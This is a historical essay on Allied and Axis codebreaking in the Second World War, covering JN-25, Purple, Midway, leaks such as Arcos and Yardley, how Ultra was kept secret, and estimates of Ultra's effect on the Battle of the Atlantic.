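Progress was slow before Pearl Harbor because the Japanese kept changing the books. They brought in a new code book in December 1940 and new additives three times in 1941, the last on 4 December. Each time the additives changed, the codebreakers had to begin the stripping again, though the code groups kept their meanings. By August 1941 they had recovered about 2,000 groups, mostly numerals and stock phrases. NSA calls this 4 per cent of the code book, though 2,000 out of 27,500 is 7 per cent. British codebreakers in Singapore had recovered about as many, but from different parts of the book, so each side doubled its total when they exchanged lists. That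 would make about 15 per cent, close to the 10 to 15 per cent given in an NSA booklet on Midway, but still too little to read the messages.

### Why Purple gave no warning of Pearl Harbor

The Americans used the name Magic for the intelligence they got from Japanese diplomatic ciphers. It gave Washington Tokyo's instructions to its ambassadors and, in the last hours of peace, showed that Japan was breaking off its talks with the United States. But the Japanese navy had no need to tell ambassadors where its carriers were going, so even perfect decrypts of the diplomatic cipher Purple could not have revealed the plan to attack Pearl Harbor.

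The Japanese navy's own messages were a better place to look, but the success with Purple drew effort away from them. According to NSA, American political leaders were so keen on the diplomatic decrypts that Washington's few codebreakers spent most of their time producing them. The U.S. Navy says its codebreaking station in Hawaii got permission to work on the current version of JN-25 only after the attack.

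The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave a different explanation in her book on Pearl Harbor. She argued that the Americans had plenty of signals of an attack but could not pick them out from the "noise", other information that pointed elsewhere. The publisher's summary, Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, adds that the signals were scattered among several agencies, and that bureaucracy delayed some and security rules suppressed others. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines as possible targets, as well as Pearl Harbor. Earlier false alarms had made people less alert. American planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it had no hope of winning.

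This explains well why officials who expected a war did not expect it to start in Hawaii. It is less convincing about the codebreaking, because the most important signals were missing. Wohlstetter accepted that the Americans lacked the date and a list of targets. She also wrote before the government declassified most of its wartime intelligence records in the 1970s, so she had little chance to judge what the navy might have learned from JN-25. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* blames both gaps in what the Americans knew and their failure to interpret the signs they had, which seems right.

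### Midway

After Pearl Harbor, three American stations worked on JN-25 and exchanged their results by radio. One was in Hawaii under Commander Joseph Rochefort, one was in Washington, and the third moved from the Philippines to Melbourne as the Japanese advanced. Parker's *A Priceless Advantage* dates the break to 13 March 1942. The stations never got close to reading everything. In late May Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, told Washington that the stations intercepted about 60 per cent of Japanese messages and decoded 40 per cent of those, or roughly a quarter of the total.

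The codebreakers could tell that the Japanese were preparing a large operation against a place they called AF. In March, codebreakers in the Philippines had already identified AF as Midway, an American-held atoll northwest of Hawaii, partly because the Japanese used designators beginning with A for American places. On 7 May Rochefort's station translated the agenda of a Japanese conference on air tactics for a landing. On 18 May a message from the carrier commander revealed that his aircraft would attack from the northwest.

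Nimitz was convinced that AF was Midway, but some naval analysts in Washington thought it might be Samoa, Hawaii or even the American West Coast. Jasper Holmes, an officer at the Hawaii station who knew about Midway's water supply, suggested a trick. The navy told the island's commander, over an undersea cable the Japanese could not tap, to report a water shortage by radio in plain English. The Japanese heard the report, and on 22 May codebreakers in Melbourne decrypted a Japanese message saying that AF had only enough water for two weeks.

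Parker first wrote that there was no direct evidence the episode had happened, because he had found no trace of it in the fleet's files. Donald Showers, a retired admiral, then wrote to say he had been sitting at the next desk when Holmes made the suggestion. Parker published Showers's account in *Revisiting the Dispute over the Identification of "AF" as Midway*. The trick is the most famous part of the story, but it probably made little difference to the battle. On 18 May, four days before Melbourne read the message, Nimitz had already told his carriers to hurry back to Pearl Harbor. The decrypt mainly settled the argument in Washington.

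The codebreakers still needed the date of the attack, which the Japanese enciphered separately. Rochefort's station solved the date cipher around 25 May and predicted that the Japanese would attack the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, on 3 June and Midway on 4 June. From 27 May the Japanese used a new cipher with JN-25, and the Americans could read almost nothing sent after that.

Nimitz now had to decide how much to rely on these messages. General Delos Emmons, the army commander in Hawaii, warned him to plan for what the Japanese could do, including attacking Oahu, rather than for what they seemed to intend. Nimitz had assigned an officer to argue against the evidence at every opportunity, but heard nothing that changed his mind. He sent all three available carriers to wait northeast of Midway, including the *Yorktown*, which had come back damaged from the Battle of the Coral Sea. Admiral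 Robert Theobald, who commanded the force defending the Aleutians, received intelligence from the same stations and took it for a Japanese trick. He stationed his main force 400 miles south of its base at Kodiak. The Japanese bombed Dutch Harbor, in the Aleutians, on 3 June, as Rochefort had predicted.

The Japanese missed warnings of their own. Their radio analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent, and suspected that an American force was at sea. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commanding the operation from a battleship hundreds of miles behind his carriers, never passed this on to them. He may have assumed that they already knew, or been unwilling to break radio silence. *Battle of Midway* (Cox, 2017) recounts that in a war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans did just what Nimitz later did, and the umpire ruled it impossible.

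Yamamoto had far more ships than Nimitz, but he spread them so widely that only his four carriers and their escorts could take part in the main fight. Cox counts 248 aircraft on those carriers, against 233 on the three American carriers and 127 on Midway. Codebreaking gave Nimitz surprise and a fairly even battle, but his pilots still had to find and hit the enemy.

The Americans nearly failed. On the morning of 4 June they lost 42 torpedo bombers, none of which scored a hit. The dive-bombers from the *Hornet* never found the Japanese. Those from the *Enterprise* flew too far south and were running low on fuel when their leader, Wade McClusky, saw a single destroyer heading northeast at high speed. It had stayed behind to attack an American submarine, and McClusky guessed correctly that it was trying to catch up with the carriers. He reached them at about 10:20, just as the *Yorktown*'s dive-bombers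 arrived. The *Yorktown*'s planes had taken off much later but flown a more direct route. Cox (2017), in *The Victory—Barely*, calls the timing "a total fluke". The Japanese fighters were fighting off the last torpedo bombers at low altitude and did not see the dive-bombers until it was too late.

Within five minutes three of the four carriers were on fire. The Americans nearly hit only two, because both of McClusky's squadrons dived on the same ship. Lieutenant Richard Best noticed the mistake, pulled out with two other aircraft and attacked the *Akagi*, which they destroyed with a single direct hit. Cox thinks the *Akagi*'s aircraft could otherwise have seriously damaged or sunk all three American carriers. The fourth Japanese carrier, the *Hiryu*, crippled the *Yorktown* before American dive-bombers set it on fire that afternoon.

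At Midway, Japan lost all four carriers, a heavy cruiser, 248 aircraft and more than 3,000 men. The United States lost the *Yorktown*, a destroyer, about 145 aircraft and 307 men, according to Cox's *H-Gram 006* for the Naval History and Heritage Command. Nimitz later called the battle "essentially a victory of intelligence", and Cox agrees up to a point. Without the decrypts, Nimitz would have had little reason to keep three carriers off Midway, but even with them he could have lost the carriers if his luck had been slightly worse.

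### Convoys and the ambassador in Berlin

Other Japanese messages were useful for years, though they seldom decided anything on a particular day. Japan depended on merchant ships to supply its forces and bring home raw materials, and it used a separate code for them. Once the Americans broke that code, they could read the convoys' routine reports, which gave the ships' expected positions for the following days. A submarine could then wait ahead of a convoy instead of searching the ocean for it.

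Cox writes that American submarines went on to inflict more losses on the Japanese than any other American weapon, and that 52 of the submarines were lost. He credits working torpedoes and more aggressive captains as well as the decrypts, and does not try to estimate how much each contributed. The torpedoes certainly mattered. At Midway, the submarine *Nautilus* fired four at a burning, motionless carrier. Only one hit, and it failed to explode. Japanese sailors in the water used part of it as a float.

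Breaking Purple proved most useful against Germany. Hiroshi Oshima, Japan's ambassador in Berlin, had access to Hitler and used the Purple machine to encrypt his reports to Tokyo. Hannah, in a profile of Rowlett, calls the decrypts a primary source on Hitler's intentions in Europe. In late 1943 Oshima toured the German defences on the French coast and sent home a detailed description, which helped make up for the lack of Ultra from France at that time. Japan kept using Purple until the end of the war, and the Germans could not protect what they told Oshima by securing their own ciphers.

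## How was the secret protected, and what did exposure cost?

In May 1927 the British government exposed its best source on the Soviet Union when the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams to the House of Commons. Police had raided the London offices of Arcos, a Soviet trading company that shared a building with the Soviet trade delegation, to look for a missing military document, but did not find it. Baldwin wanted to break off relations with Moscow and used the telegrams because he needed better evidence than the raid had produced.

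Baldwin's speech, printed in the record of parliamentary debates (Hansard, 1927), did little to hide how the government had got the telegrams. He said only that they had come into its possession, but he gave their dates, senders and recipients, and in the middle of one he explained that a word was missing. A spy who copied the telegram inside the embassy would probably have had every word, but a codebreaker with an incomplete code book might not. David Lloyd George, a former prime minister, then asked Baldwin to print the documents with their headings, because the headings showed where the documents came from. Baldwin promised to publish in full the one he had quoted only in part.

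Moscow moved its most secret messages to one-time pads. The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls the publication counterproductive for this reason. British codebreakers then read almost no high-grade Soviet diplomatic traffic for the rest of the interwar period. The later Venona project recovered some Soviet messages only because of a mistake in making the pads.

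Germany already knew from books published in the 1920s that the British had read its messages during the First World War, but in 1927 it saw the decrypts themselves. According to NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), an American lawyer got hold of more than 10,000 decrypts in London in 1925, took several hundred of them abroad, and later gave these to the German government during a lawsuit. Within weeks the German army and foreign ministry began urgent work on better ciphers. NSA counts the plugboard Enigma among the direct results. The Germans might have added a plugboard anyway, but it accounted for almost all of the machine's settings, so the leak did serious damage.

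The next exposure came from the Americans' own former chief codebreaker, Herbert Yardley. He had run the Cipher Bureau, a secret office in New York, until the government closed it in 1929. Short of money, he published *The American Black Chamber* in 1931. He described, among much else, how his office had read Japan's instructions to its delegates at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, so American negotiators knew how small a fleet Japan would accept. NSA's *Herbert Yardley* (2018) points out that he broke no law, because none covered what he did. The Saturday Evening Post's *Edward Snowden's Forgotten Predecessor* puts sales at 17,000 in the United States and almost twice that in Japan. According to the history website Bunk, the Japanese government bought more than 100 copies and sent them to its embassies to encourage them to strengthen their codes.

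It is hard to say how much the book harmed the United States. Yardley exaggerated his successes, and Smithsonian magazine's *The Spy Who Exposed the Secrets of the Black Chamber* uses his own claim of 45,000 deciphered telegrams. Tokyo may also have been warned earlier. Bunk mentions a Japanese bribe of $7,000, and NSA's *Herbert O. Yardley Collection* includes papers from 1968 on an investigation into claims that he had worked for Japan. Japan did adopt cipher machines in the 1930s. Yardley thought such machines would make messages "absolutely indecipherable", but Friedman's team broke them. The Americans therefore recovered from this exposure, while the British never recovered from Arcos.

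### The Zimmermann telegram

Ten years before Arcos, the British had used a decrypt to far greater effect without exposing their codebreakers. In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, secretly offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, with Texas, New Mexico and Arizona as the reward. Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking office, deciphered most of his telegram. The British wanted to show it to the Americans because it might bring them into the war.

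*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in NSA's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, describes three difficulties. The Germans might discover Room 40, and the Americans might learn that Britain was reading their diplomatic cables, because Berlin had sent the telegram through the American embassy. The text also still had gaps, which could make it look like a forgery.

Admiral Reginald Hall, the director of naval intelligence, found a way round all of them. The German embassy in Mexico did not have the new code, so the embassy in Washington had forwarded the telegram in an older one that Room 40 could read almost completely. Hall obtained a copy of this version from the telegraph office in Mexico City, which let him fill the gaps and tell the Americans that he had got the telegram in Mexico. The copy also carried Washington's forwarding date, 19 January, instead of Berlin's date, 16 January, which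 would lead the Germans to look for a leak at the Mexican end. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* adds that the British were ready to sacrifice the older code if the trick failed. An American official in London then deciphered Western Union's copy with a key from Room 40, so President Wilson could truthfully say that his own people had deciphered it.

The German inquiry concluded on 4 April 1917, two days before the United States entered the war, that somebody had probably betrayed the text. The investigators ruled out the new code largely because the published telegram had the later date. They thought the Americans were unlikely to have broken the old code because the published text had no gaps, even in "Arizona", which took four code groups. They found that nobody had changed the combination on the Washington embassy's code cabinet since 1902, and that twelve officials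 could have opened the file. The officials' superiors vouched for all twelve, but the investigators still thought treason more likely than codebreaking. Hall had succeeded partly because he filled in the missing words, whereas Baldwin drew attention to a missing word.

### The rules for Ultra

To protect Ultra, the Allies had to hide the origin of thousands of messages for years while using them to fight battles. The British at first attributed the decrypts to a secret agent in German headquarters, whom they called Boniface, as the historian R. A. Ratcliff recounts in *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006). This disguised the source well but made the reports harder to believe. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, described the results for *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a post-war review by USCIB, the board that oversaw American codebreaking. Some readers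 knew the true source. Others guessed it, and Bletchley had no control over what they did with that knowledge. The rest threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels".

To protect Ultra, the Allies came to rely on telling only a few people the truth and watching them closely. Group Captain F. W. Winterbotham, an RAF intelligence officer, organised special liaison units, small teams attached to the main headquarters in the field. Each unit had its own ciphers for Ultra. Winterbotham's rules, quoted in Macfilos' *Ultra secret sensationalist nonsense* (2021), required the unit's officer to deliver each message personally to the commander or a named member of his staff. The unit later took back the copies and destroyed them. An Anglo-American agreement released by the Department of Defense gave the heads of these units direct access to the commander-in-chief, so a fairly junior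 officer could warn a general who was about to endanger the source.

The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which the Americans agreed with the British for the Pacific and Asia, normally limited access at an army headquarters to six posts: the commander, his chief of staff, a deputy for each, and the senior intelligence and operations officers. Each man also had to sign a form after a briefing on the source. An officer who moved to another job lost his access, and his superiors were supposed to avoid sending him anywhere he might be captured. The regulations also banned any mention of Ultra in war diaries.

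The regulations were just as strict about what commanders did with the intelligence, and forbade any risk to the source for a brief tactical advantage. If Ultra revealed a ship's position, commanders could not attack it until a reconnaissance aircraft had flown over or they had arranged some other plausible explanation. The enemy crew would see the aircraft and assume it had found them. Officers briefing pilots could give only details that might have come from another source. Orders to lower units could never include the exact time or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship known only from Ultra.

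USCIB's review describes how the US Navy adapted these methods. In the Atlantic, the Navy gave its commanders U-boat positions as if they came from direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal. In the Pacific, it sent submarine captains the routes of Japanese convoys in messages full of American slang, so they would not read like translations from Japanese. The review concluded that such rules had protected the source while allowing the fullest use of the intelligence, but its own evidence shows that secrecy also caused disputes between allies. The Americans did not tell French units under their command about Ultra, and for about six months the French First Army protested at American estimates of the enemy facing it, whose source the American officers could not reveal. The Americans put the Germans at a quarter of the French army's strength, while the French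 put them at four times that strength.

Secrecy had done more harm before Pearl Harbor. The congressional investigators quoted in the same review found that officials had taken more care to hide their ability to read Japanese messages than to use the contents. Many Washington policymakers dealing with Japan never saw the most relevant intelligence.

### Yamamoto, the *Chicago Tribune* and Dewey

In mid-April 1943 American codebreakers read the timetable for an inspection tour by Admiral Yamamoto, who had commanded the Japanese fleet at Midway. He was due to fly from Rabaul to an airfield near the island of Bougainville on 18 April. Nimitz asked his intelligence officer whether Japan had anyone as good to replace Yamamoto. The officer thought not, and Nimitz approved an attack. Sixteen American fighters flew more than 400 miles, low over the sea, and met Yamamoto's aircraft almost exactly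 when and where they expected it. They shot it down and killed him.

The War Department's regulations later prohibited this sort of use. The pilots needed the precise time and place, and no reconnaissance flight could explain how they knew them. The Americans spread a story that Allied observers hidden in the islands had seen Yamamoto leave, and flew further patrols over the area to make the first one look routine. They also kept quiet about his death until Japan announced it in May. Rumours of the real explanation soon spread among American servicemen, but the Japanese navy did not conclude that the Americans could read its code. Nimitz had risked losing access to a code that was guiding the whole submarine campaign, which mattered far more than killing one admiral. His gamble paid off mainly because the Japanese misjudged what had happened.

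The *Chicago Tribune* had put the same source at risk a year earlier. On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, it reported that the US Navy had known Japan's plan in advance, and listed the Japanese ships. While on a ship bringing survivors of the Coral Sea home, its reporter Stanley Johnston had seen the list, which came from one of Nimitz's messages. He did not mention codebreaking, but a Japanese reader could have guessed that it was the source. The government tried to prosecute, but the navy refused to let witnesses explain to the grand jury why the article was dangerous, since that meant revealing the secret, and the jury declined to charge anyone. In the public argument that followed, a congressman said in the House that the navy had broken the Japanese code.

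Historians have found no good evidence that anyone in Tokyo noticed the article. Some American officers blamed the newspaper when Japan introduced a new version of its naval code that August, but Japan replaced its code books regularly. The prosecution probably publicised the secret more than Johnston's article had.

In 1944 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, had to share the secret with Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, in order to protect it. Dewey seemed ready to accuse President Roosevelt of having known from Japanese messages that an attack was coming in 1941. Marshall wrote him a letter on 25 September, which the NSA has since released. According to HistoryNet, Colonel Carter Clarke took it to Dewey in Tulsa, travelling in civilian clothes. Marshall began by asking Dewey to stop reading unless he would promise to tell nobody what followed.

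Dewey would not promise, because he had seen the word "cryptograph" and thought he already knew some of what the letter would say. He also could not believe that a general would write such a letter to a candidate without Roosevelt's knowledge. In a second letter two days later, also released by NSA, Marshall gave his word that Roosevelt knew nothing about it. He asked Dewey to keep secret only what Dewey did not already know or later learn from someone else.

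Marshall then told him what a speech about Pearl Harbor could put at risk. Oshima was still using the same system as in 1941, and the Americans relied on decrypts of his reports from Berlin and on other decrypts that guided their submarines. To show how easily they could lose such intelligence, Marshall described how American agents had secretly searched the Japanese embassy's offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers. Japan then changed its military attachés' code worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new one.

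The Washington Examiner's *Memo reveals how much FDR 'hated' foe Thomas Dewey* confirms that Dewey kept silent. He lost the election. Because his silence was voluntary, one of the Allies' most valuable sources depended for several weeks on the restraint of a politician with good reason to talk.

### Coventry

The best-known story about protecting Ultra, that Prime Minister Winston Churchill let Coventry be bombed to keep the secret, is almost certainly false. German bombers destroyed much of the city's centre and killed more than 500 people on the night of 14 November 1940. Winterbotham later wrote that a decrypt had named Coventry that afternoon, and that Churchill had to choose between warning the city and keeping the secret.

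Hinsley searched the records for the official history of British intelligence and found no decrypt that had identified Coventry in time. Bletchley knew that the Germans were planning an unusually heavy raid, code-named Moonlight Sonata, but the air staff thought the most likely target was London or somewhere else in the south. A captured airman had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but he seemed to be talking about a different raid. The British identified the target only on the afternoon of the attack, when they detected the radio beams that would guide the bombers to it. They did not need to protect Ultra then, because the beams were a separate source.

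Churchill's behaviour also fits this account. He had set out for the country that afternoon, but turned back when he read that a big raid was coming, because he expected it to hit London. The RAF tried to stop the attack by bombing German airfields, flying more than a hundred fighter sorties and jamming the beams, though on the wrong settings. These efforts did very little damage to the bombers, but they show that the government had not decided to do nothing. In any case, a few hours would have been very little time to evacuate a city.

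Commanders did make smaller sacrifices of this kind. In June 1941 the Admiralty knew from Enigma decrypts where a group of German supply ships was. It decided to spare two of them because sinking all of them would look suspicious. British warships then came across those two by chance and captured or destroyed them as well.

### Why the Germans kept trusting Enigma

After these losses the German navy investigated and decided that Enigma was safe. It investigated again several times, as did other German services, always with the same result. In August 1943, U-boat headquarters recorded a warning from an agent in the US Navy that the Americans were reading Enigma messages, but did little about it, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book.

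One reason for this confidence, as Miller notes, was the enormous number of settings. The Germans therefore worried mostly about theft. They knew the Allies might capture a machine from a U-boat, but the keys on board would expire within weeks, and they thought their emergency procedures would deal with the rest. Some of their specialists saw that many machines working from cribs might break Enigma, but they didn't think anyone would go to the trouble of building them.

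Investigators also had other explanations for every loss, many of which the Allies had supplied. After the British sank the battleship *Bismarck*, the Germans blamed loose talk and spies. When convoys avoided the waiting U-boats, or aircraft surprised U-boats on the surface, they blamed radar. In the summer of 1943 a captured British airman told them that aircraft were homing in on radiation from the U-boats' radar-warning receivers. He was wrong or lying, but U-boat headquarters believed him and ordered crews to stop using the receivers. These explanations were often partly true, because the Allies did have excellent radar and direction finding.

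Ratcliff mostly blames how the Germans organised their intelligence. The army, navy, air force and foreign ministry each had their own codebreakers, who competed for money and staff and shared little information. One service could spend years on a foreign cipher that another was already reading. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Delusions of Intelligence*, she also argues that the Germans reacted to security problems rather than trying to anticipate them. The Allies, by contrast, had teams that attacked their own ciphers. In the German navy, the officers who ran Enigma also judged whether it was secure, and no office collected the suspicious incidents from all the services. Ratcliff thinks Nazism had little to do with it. The foreign ministry's inquiry into the Zimmermann telegram suggests that any large organisation could make the same mistake.

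The British were almost as slow as the Germans to suspect their own ciphers. From early 1942 until June 1943, German naval codebreakers read much of the cipher that the Allies used for Atlantic convoys. The British replaced it after Enigma decrypts showed that the U-boats were acting on the contents. Better organisation helped the British discover the breach, but so did these decrypts, which gave them a kind of proof the Germans never had. Captain Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the German navy's codebreaking service, argued that if the Allies had broken Enigma, he would have seen signs of it in the Allied messages his service was reading. He saw none because the Allies sent Ultra only in separate, stronger ciphers.

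The inquiries were of some use to Germany. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, never quite believed their findings, and his unease helped bring in the separate key and fourth rotor that shut Bletchley out for ten months in 1942. The Allies could therefore lose the source to a German precaution even while investigators declared Enigma secure in every official report.

### Silence until 1974

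The Americans revealed within months of the war's end that they had broken the Japanese diplomatic cipher machine. In December 1945 the congressional committee on Pearl Harbor published one of Marshall's letters to Dewey, as a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past shows. The committee's report of July 1946, quoted in a lecture that NSA has released, described Magic in detail. The British kept Ultra secret for almost three more decades. Thousands of veterans said nothing even to their families. One, whose son writes for Macfilos, would say only that he had done intelligence work in the RAF.

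This silence convinced the Germans again that Enigma had been secure. Ratcliff writes that former officers dismissed as wishful thinking a 1967 Polish book that revealed the pre-war break. In 1970 Bonatz insisted that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly, because he had talked to many of their specialists since the war and was sure they would have boasted about it. Then in 1974 Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret*. He wrote it from memory and was wrong about Coventry, but he correctly reported that the Allies had broken Enigma.

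British officials recorded general reasons for secrecy in 1945. They did not want future enemies to improve their ciphers, or the Germans to claim that they had lost only through a trick. Britain could not have kept the secret from the Soviet Union, because John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, had already given Moscow large numbers of decrypts. No released British document shows that Britain gave or sold captured Enigma machines to other governments, especially in former colonies, in order to read their messages, although this is a popular explanation for the delay in disclosure. No one has published decrypts from such an operation either. Other countries did use the machine after 1945. Norway's security police rewired some that the Germans had left behind, and the Swiss army still had a version it had bought before the war.

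## How much did codebreaking change the outcome of the war?

Harry Hinsley made the best-known estimate, that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. In his 1992 lecture, he based the case for the lower figure on how long the Allies would have had to delay the Normandy landings without Ultra.

Hinsley argued that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942 and Britain would have lost Malta. The Allies would then have cleared North Africa in the summer of 1944 at the earliest, instead of May 1943, and would have had to postpone the invasion of France. They might instead have given up on the Mediterranean and gone straight for France, which the Americans had always preferred. But then they would have needed to bring an army and its supplies across the Atlantic, where U-boats would have sunk far more ships in 1941 and again in the winter of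 1942–43. Hinsley had no doubt that the Allies would eventually have won in the Atlantic by building ships and destroying U-boats, but he thought they would have won too late to invade in 1944.

Even a short delay to the invasion could have grown into a long one. By the spring of 1945, Germany would have finished its coastal defences and would have been bombarding Britain with flying bombs and rockets. Its jet aircraft and much better U-boats would also have been coming into service. Hinsley therefore thought 1946 was a reasonable guess for the invasion date.

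The weakest step in the argument is from a later invasion to a later end of the war. Hinsley said that nobody could know whether the Soviet Union would have defeated Germany in the meantime, or what the Allies would have done with the atomic bomb. The war in Europe would have lasted two more years only if the Red Army had failed to win by itself and the United States had not used the bomb on Germany. Neither is a safe assumption, since the Red Army had been advancing since 1943 and the bomb was ready by the summer of 1945. Hinsley's two years are better read as a delay to the invasion, and the lecture does not support a figure of four years.

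Other people who knew the subject well gave shorter delays. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and colleagues, 1977) prints three talks from a symposium held that year. Patrick Beesly, who had helped track U-boats for the Admiralty, wondered what would have happened if the invasion had slipped to 1945. Jürgen Rohwer, a German naval historian and veteran, thought victory in the Atlantic would have come "months, perhaps many months, later", and that the war might then have ended with an atomic bomb on Berlin. In that case Germany might have surrendered only a few months later than it did.

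### The convoys of 1941

All these estimates depend heavily on the Atlantic. In the four months to the end of June 1941, U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month. Bletchley then began reading messages in the main naval key with little delay, and the Admiralty steered convoys around the waiting U-boats. Average losses for the rest of the year fell to 120,000 tons a month.

If the earlier rate had continued, the U-boats would have sunk about 970,000 tons more than they did. Hinsley cited 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, a figure historians usually credit to Rohwer. That estimate is higher because it allows for the growing number of U-boats. The average number at sea in the Atlantic rose from about 18 in April to 36 in August, according to *Start of Wolf Packs*, a chapter of a US Navy analysis.

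That allowance is the least certain part of the estimate. According to the same analysis, experienced U-boat commanders were in short supply, so twice as many boats would not necessarily have sunk twice as many ships. British escorts had also done so well in March that the Germans changed their U-boat tactics in April, before the decrypts arrived. By October, American warships were escorting convoys in the western half of the ocean. Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean, though Hinsley counts this as another effect of Ultra because it was a response to the sinking of Axis supply ships.

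*Enigma* (Oehlen, 2025), a statistical study by an economist at Stockholm University, found no dramatic fall in the number of ships sunk around the time the Allies first read the U-boats' messages. Oehlen suggests that the Allies needed time to learn how to use the messages. The finding is a problem for Hinsley's argument, though keeping losses steady while the number of U-boats doubled would still have been an achievement.

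Even good decrypts could not protect every convoy. In October 1941 Bletchley worked out where a group of U-boats was gathering, and the Allies twice diverted a slow convoy, SC.48, to avoid them. On 15 October a U-boat on its way to a new position ran into the convoy by chance and called in others. They sank nine ships and torpedoed an American destroyer, the *Kearny*, seven weeks before Pearl Harbor.

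### The 1942 blackout as an experiment

Bletchley's loss of the U-boat key from February to December 1942 looks like a natural experiment in how the Allies fared in the Atlantic without the decrypts. HistoryNet puts Allied shipping losses at more than 5.6 million tons between February and November, a monthly rate more than four times that of late 1941.

Much of that increase had other causes. The United States had entered the war in December 1941, and the U-boats had moved to its coast, where merchant ships were sailing alone and unescorted. The U-boats there also hunted alone and had little need for radio, so Bletchley would have had few useful messages to read. Rohwer concluded that the blackout made only a limited difference before July. The British had learned that the U-boats were coming and warned Washington, but according to Beesly the US Navy had no office like the Admiralty's to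 turn such warnings into orders.

The convoys between North America and Britain offer a fairer comparison. Rohwer worked out what share of them the U-boats managed to find:

| Period | Allied reading of U-boat messages | Convoys found |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 1941 | Almost immediate | 4% |
| September–December 1941 | Short delays | 18% |
| July–December 1942 | None until mid-December | 34% |
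| January 1943 | Often immediate | 20% |

In the second half of 1942 there were an average of about 24 U-boats on this route, only a few more than a year earlier, yet they found convoys far more often. In January 1943 there were about 40, so each U-boat's chance of finding a convoy had fallen by almost two-thirds since the decrypts came back.

These figures are good evidence that rerouting worked, but its effect was probably smaller than they indicate. The North Atlantic weather was terrible that winter. The International Churchill Society (2024) notes that U-boat crews could see very little from a low conning tower in heavy seas, and that the sinkings resumed once the weather improved in March. Finding a convoy also didn't always lead to a battle. Of the 34 per cent that the U-boats found in late 1942, more than half got away, mostly because their escorts could locate a shadowing U-boat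 by its radio signals and drive it off.

In March 1943 even recent decrypts were not enough to protect the convoys. About sixty U-boats were on the route, too many to steer around, and for part of the month Bletchley could not read their key. In the first twenty days the U-boats attacked four eastbound convoys and sank 40 of their 202 ships. The Allies still won within two months, as new escort groups with small aircraft carriers reached the convoys and long-range aircraft began to cover the mid-ocean gap that had been out of range. The escorts and aircraft both carried radar that could detect surfaced U-boats. Ships sunk in convoy fell by two-thirds, and Dönitz withdrew the U-boats in May.

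Hinsley gave Ultra sole credit for the successful rerouting, but called it only one of the factors in this offensive. Rohwer ranked it first among them. Their disagreement is hard to settle because the new ships, aircraft and radar arrived at almost the same time as the decrypts resumed, and because the Allies used Ultra to learn which convoys were in danger, which made the new forces more effective.

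### Sceptics and statistics

*Decoding History* (Gardner, 1999) is the most thorough sceptical account of Ultra's role in the Atlantic. Gardner objected to histories that explained the outcome almost entirely by Ultra. *Derek Law's Bibliography*, a guide to naval books, reports Gardner's conclusion that Ultra was "useful and very occasionally crucial" as one part of a complicated campaign. Bell (2001), reviewing the book, agreed that historians had often exaggerated Ultra's importance after 1974.

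Oehlen tried to measure the effect directly. He used software to extract the contents of 43,272 decrypted U-boat messages from December 1942 to the end of the war, and matched them to the 676 U-boats on patrol in that period. He compared U-boats whose position the Allies had just read with others at sea on the same day. On an average day, a U-boat had a 0.89 per cent chance of sinking a merchant ship. For at least five days after a decrypted position report, that chance was 0.72 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80 per cent.

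There were 7,443 such reports. Multiplying them by 0.72 per cent and by six days gives about 322 ships saved by rerouting. Oehlen added 99 more that he thinks were saved because the decrypts helped the Allies destroy the U-boats that would have sunk them, for a total of 421. U-boats sank 601 merchant ships in those months, so on his estimate Ultra prevented about 40 per cent of the losses that would otherwise have occurred.

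The total may be too high, because a U-boat that reported its position twice in one week counts twice. U-boats also didn't report at random. One that had just fired its torpedoes at a convoy had a reason to report and fewer torpedoes left for another attack. Oehlen partly dealt with this by leaving out messages that mentioned convoys, and got similar results.

He also found a cleverer test, though it is less convincing than the comparison of individual U-boats. The Germans changed some of the naval Enigma's settings only on odd dates, so Bletchley had less to find on even ones. In 1944 and 1945 it broke the keys for even dates eight hours sooner on average, and U-boats hit 23 per cent fewer merchant ships on those dates. That effect seems too large, since the share of messages read within twelve hours rose only from 23 to 29 per cent. When Bletchley could not read the key at all, odd and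 even dates differed by about the same number of ships, but losses were much higher then, so the difference was proportionally small and could have been chance.

Oehlen's study is the best available evidence that the decrypts saved a large number of ships after 1942. It does not cover 1941, when Britain's shortage of ships was worst and Hinsley thought Ultra alone had made the difference. By 1944 the Allies could replace the ships they lost, and before the war ended they cancelled hundreds of contracts for new ones.

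### What the Germans were reading

The B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, read the Allied convoy cipher, Naval Cypher No. 3, until June 1943, according to StrategyPage's *The Enigma Traitors*. Only 6 to 10 per cent of its decrypts reached the U-boats in time to be useful, but this was sometimes enough.

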